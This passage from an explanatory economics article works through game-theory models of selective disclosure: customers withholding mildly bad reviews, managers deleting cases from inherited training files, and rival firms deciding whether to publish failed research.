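−0.05 + 0.8 × 0.125 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.04

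She says nothing. If her experience had left her only 30 per cent sure, the expected loss would have been too large, and she would have posted a warning. Bénabou and Vellodi prove that customers post good and very bad experiences and withhold mildly bad ones in every equilibrium where silence leads Bob to try a product he would otherwise have rejected. Silence is therefore bad news on average, but not bad enough to stop Bob from trying the product.

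Ann distorts her behavior for her successors' benefit by staying silent, like the altruistic professor who chose a paper he expected to fail. Her silence also misleads Bob and Carol, who are more optimistic than they would be if they knew what she knows, and Carol may buy when she should not. A rule forcing Ann to post would correct their beliefs but end the experiment, and they would lose the expected gain of 0.04.

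A subsidy raises α, the share of customers who find reviewing worthwhile. If α were only 0.5, Bob would be less likely to pass on what he learned. Ann's silence would then leave the other two worse off by 0.0125 on average, so she would post her experience. Raising α to 0.8 makes her withhold it. The total number of reviews would still rise unless more than three in eight customers had an experience like hers, but readers would see fewer mildly bad reviews.

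At higher values of α, the effect reverses. When nearly everyone can review, Bob can no longer attribute Ann's silence to a lack of opportunity. He infers that she is hiding something and stops buying, so she gains nothing by keeping quiet. Bénabou and Vellodi prove that as α rises, the range of withheld experiences first widens and then narrows. A small subsidy can therefore make reviews more selective, while a large one can make them more complete but discourage people from trying products that deserve a second chance.

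### Records that each holder can edit

Customers in Bénabou and Vellodi's model can withhold only their own experiences, but people who inherit a record can also remove what others put in it. In *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, Antić and Pei (2026) study managers who pass training files on to new recruits. Each manager wants the recruits to believe that hard work pays, because she benefits from their effort. She can add a case she has seen or delete cases she inherited, but she cannot invent any. Antić and Pei's February 2026 draft applies the same model to parents who choose which family stories to tell their children.

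Antić and Pei find that a more reliable archive makes managers more selective, because of what recruits infer from each case in the file. A file with many cases has probably passed through many managers since it was last lost, so those managers have probably deleted many failures. Adding a modest success therefore gives recruits some good news, but it also suggests to them that more failures were deleted.

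Suppose a case can be a major success, a modest success or a failure. If hard work pays, the chances of the three are 30, 45 and 25 per cent. If it does not, they are 10, 30 and 60 per cent. A major success therefore triples the odds that hard work pays, and a modest one multiplies them by 1.5. Let p be the chance that a manager sees a case of her own, and δ the chance that the file survives each handover. Managers pass on modest successes in some equilibrium only if

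δp/(1 − δ) < (1.5 − 1) / [0.10 × (3 − 1.5)] ≈ 3.3

The left-hand side is the expected number of cases that managers have seen since the file was last lost. If every manager sees a case, the condition holds only when the file survives less than 77 per cent of handovers. If it survives more often, managers keep only the major successes. This result assumes that managers never keep a weaker case while deleting a stronger one, and that each strictly prefers her choice.

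In other models of disclosure, including Bénabou and Vellodi's, people eventually withhold less as communication improves, because silence becomes more suspicious. Antić and Pei reach the opposite conclusion because a recruit who sees one more case does not know how many others it was chosen from.

Recruits still learn more from a reliable archive if managers use the most informative equilibrium that applies a fixed standard to every case. But they never learn for certain whether hard work is worthwhile, even when files almost never disappear. Twenty major successes in a file could mean that such successes are common or just that the file is very old. If editors had to record in each file how many cases they had seen, recruits could tell the difference.

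### Making rivals publish their failures

The World Health Organization declared in 2015 that researchers have a duty to publish negative results, and drug regulators already require companies to report their trial results. Requiring competitors to publish negative results may achieve less than compulsory disclosure did in Huddart and colleagues' model of insider trading, where it made prices more accurate. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that in a winner-takes-all race between identical firms, publication makes no difference to the firms' total payoff.

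Suppose a project costs 0.6 and has an even chance of being good. If it is good, it returns 1 to the first firm that invests. Otherwise it returns nothing. Two firms each find the fault in a bad project at a rate of 0.8 a year. If they publish failures, each can treat the other's silence as evidence that the project is good, and both are ready to invest after about three months. If they keep failures private, neither invests for at least six months, because each knows its rival may have given up without saying so.

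Publication gives the firms better information, but they respond by investing sooner. With or without publication, they invest as soon as the project is just worth its cost, so they earn nothing on average and fund a bad project two thirds of the time. If a planner could choose the date of investment, publication would help, because the firms would use the extra information to make a better decision rather than to invest sooner.

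The result also depends on measuring welfare by the firms' own profits. A government that gains more from success than the firms do would want them to publish their results, because they would then invest earlier. A government that is more worried about failure would prefer them to keep their results private and invest later.

When firms differ in how much they publish, total profit is highest if one publishes every failure and the other publishes none. The secretive firm learns from its rival and can wait longer without fear of being overtaken. In the example, the two firms then earn a total of 0.067 if they do not discount future profits.

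A rule that makes both firms publish more can therefore reduce their total profit. Suppose one firm publishes none of its failures and the other publishes half. If a regulator raises both rates by 50 percentage points, total profit falls from 0.033 to 0.027. If the loser of the race also earned 0.2 from a good project, the same rule would raise total profit from 0.233 to 0.237. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that regulators should make the race less winner-take-all before they promote transparency.

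In their model, a subsidy for publishing failures works best when it is moderate. Firms commit in advance to a publication policy. With no subsidy neither firm publishes, and with a large one both do, so in either case they are equally well informed and compete away their profits. Under the best subsidy, each firm is equally likely to publish everything or nothing, so they choose different policies half the time. This gives them an expected total profit of 0.033, not counting the subsidy.

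The model leaves out the cost of research, since firms pay only when they invest. It therefore omits one of the main arguments for publishing negative results, that other researchers can avoid spending money on ideas that have already failed.
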